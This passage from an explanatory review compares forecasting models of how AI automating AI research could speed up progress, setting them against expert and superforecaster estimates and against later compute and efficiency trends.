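The similar values of r are also weaker confirmation than they appear, because the models share sources. *GATE* and Davidson and Houlden both took their starting values for software from Erdil and colleagues, and *GATE* took its hardware value from Davidson. If those few estimates are wrong, so are several models. Cunningham and colleagues used more recent evidence on how much AI helps researchers and concluded that the loop probably wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. That doesn't contradict Tadepalli's result, which concerns where past trends would lead.

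### Expert forecasts and events since

In a 2025 pilot study, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) for their forecasts. Experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

These numbers are much lower than the 57% from Davidson and Houlden, which assumes that AI has already automated all AI research. If full automation were the only way to get a threefold acceleration, the experts' 20% would imply about a 35% chance of full automation in time, and the superforecasters' 8% about 14%. The forecasts may therefore be lower mainly because the forecasters doubt that AI will automate research in time, rather than because they expect less acceleration afterwards.

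The Full Takeoff Model's median of 2045 now looks late. According to *GATE*, the largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. If effective compute kept growing 16-fold a year, it would reach Davidson's requirement of 10^36 around 2033. Spending probably can't grow that fast for so long, and the right requirement may not be 10^36, but the date depends heavily on growth rates that have been high since 2023.

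Some of the inputs to *GATE* already look outdated. It assumes that hardware price-performance initially grows 27.5% a year and software efficiency 70%. Epoch AI has since measured 49% a year for AI chips, and most recent estimates have software efficiency at least tripling each year. *GATE* also puts the world's initial spending on software research at $5 billion a year, based on 50,000 researchers earning $100,000 each. OpenAI alone spent that much on research compute in 2024. Users can change these values, and higher starting growth would bring automation forward in the model.

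Nobody can test Davidson and Houlden's main forecast until AI automates all of AI research, but their gradual variant is closer to a prediction about the present. If its five-year rise began when the paper came out in August 2025 and leads to the median speed-up of 8, software progress would have been about 2.5 times as fast by August 2026. With compute growing as before, overall progress would have been about 1.7 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's finding of no sustained twofold acceleration. By August 2027, software progress would be almost 4 times as fast and overall progress about 2.4 times as fast. If companies still find no twofold acceleration by then, either the rise started later or the speed-up is smaller than the median.
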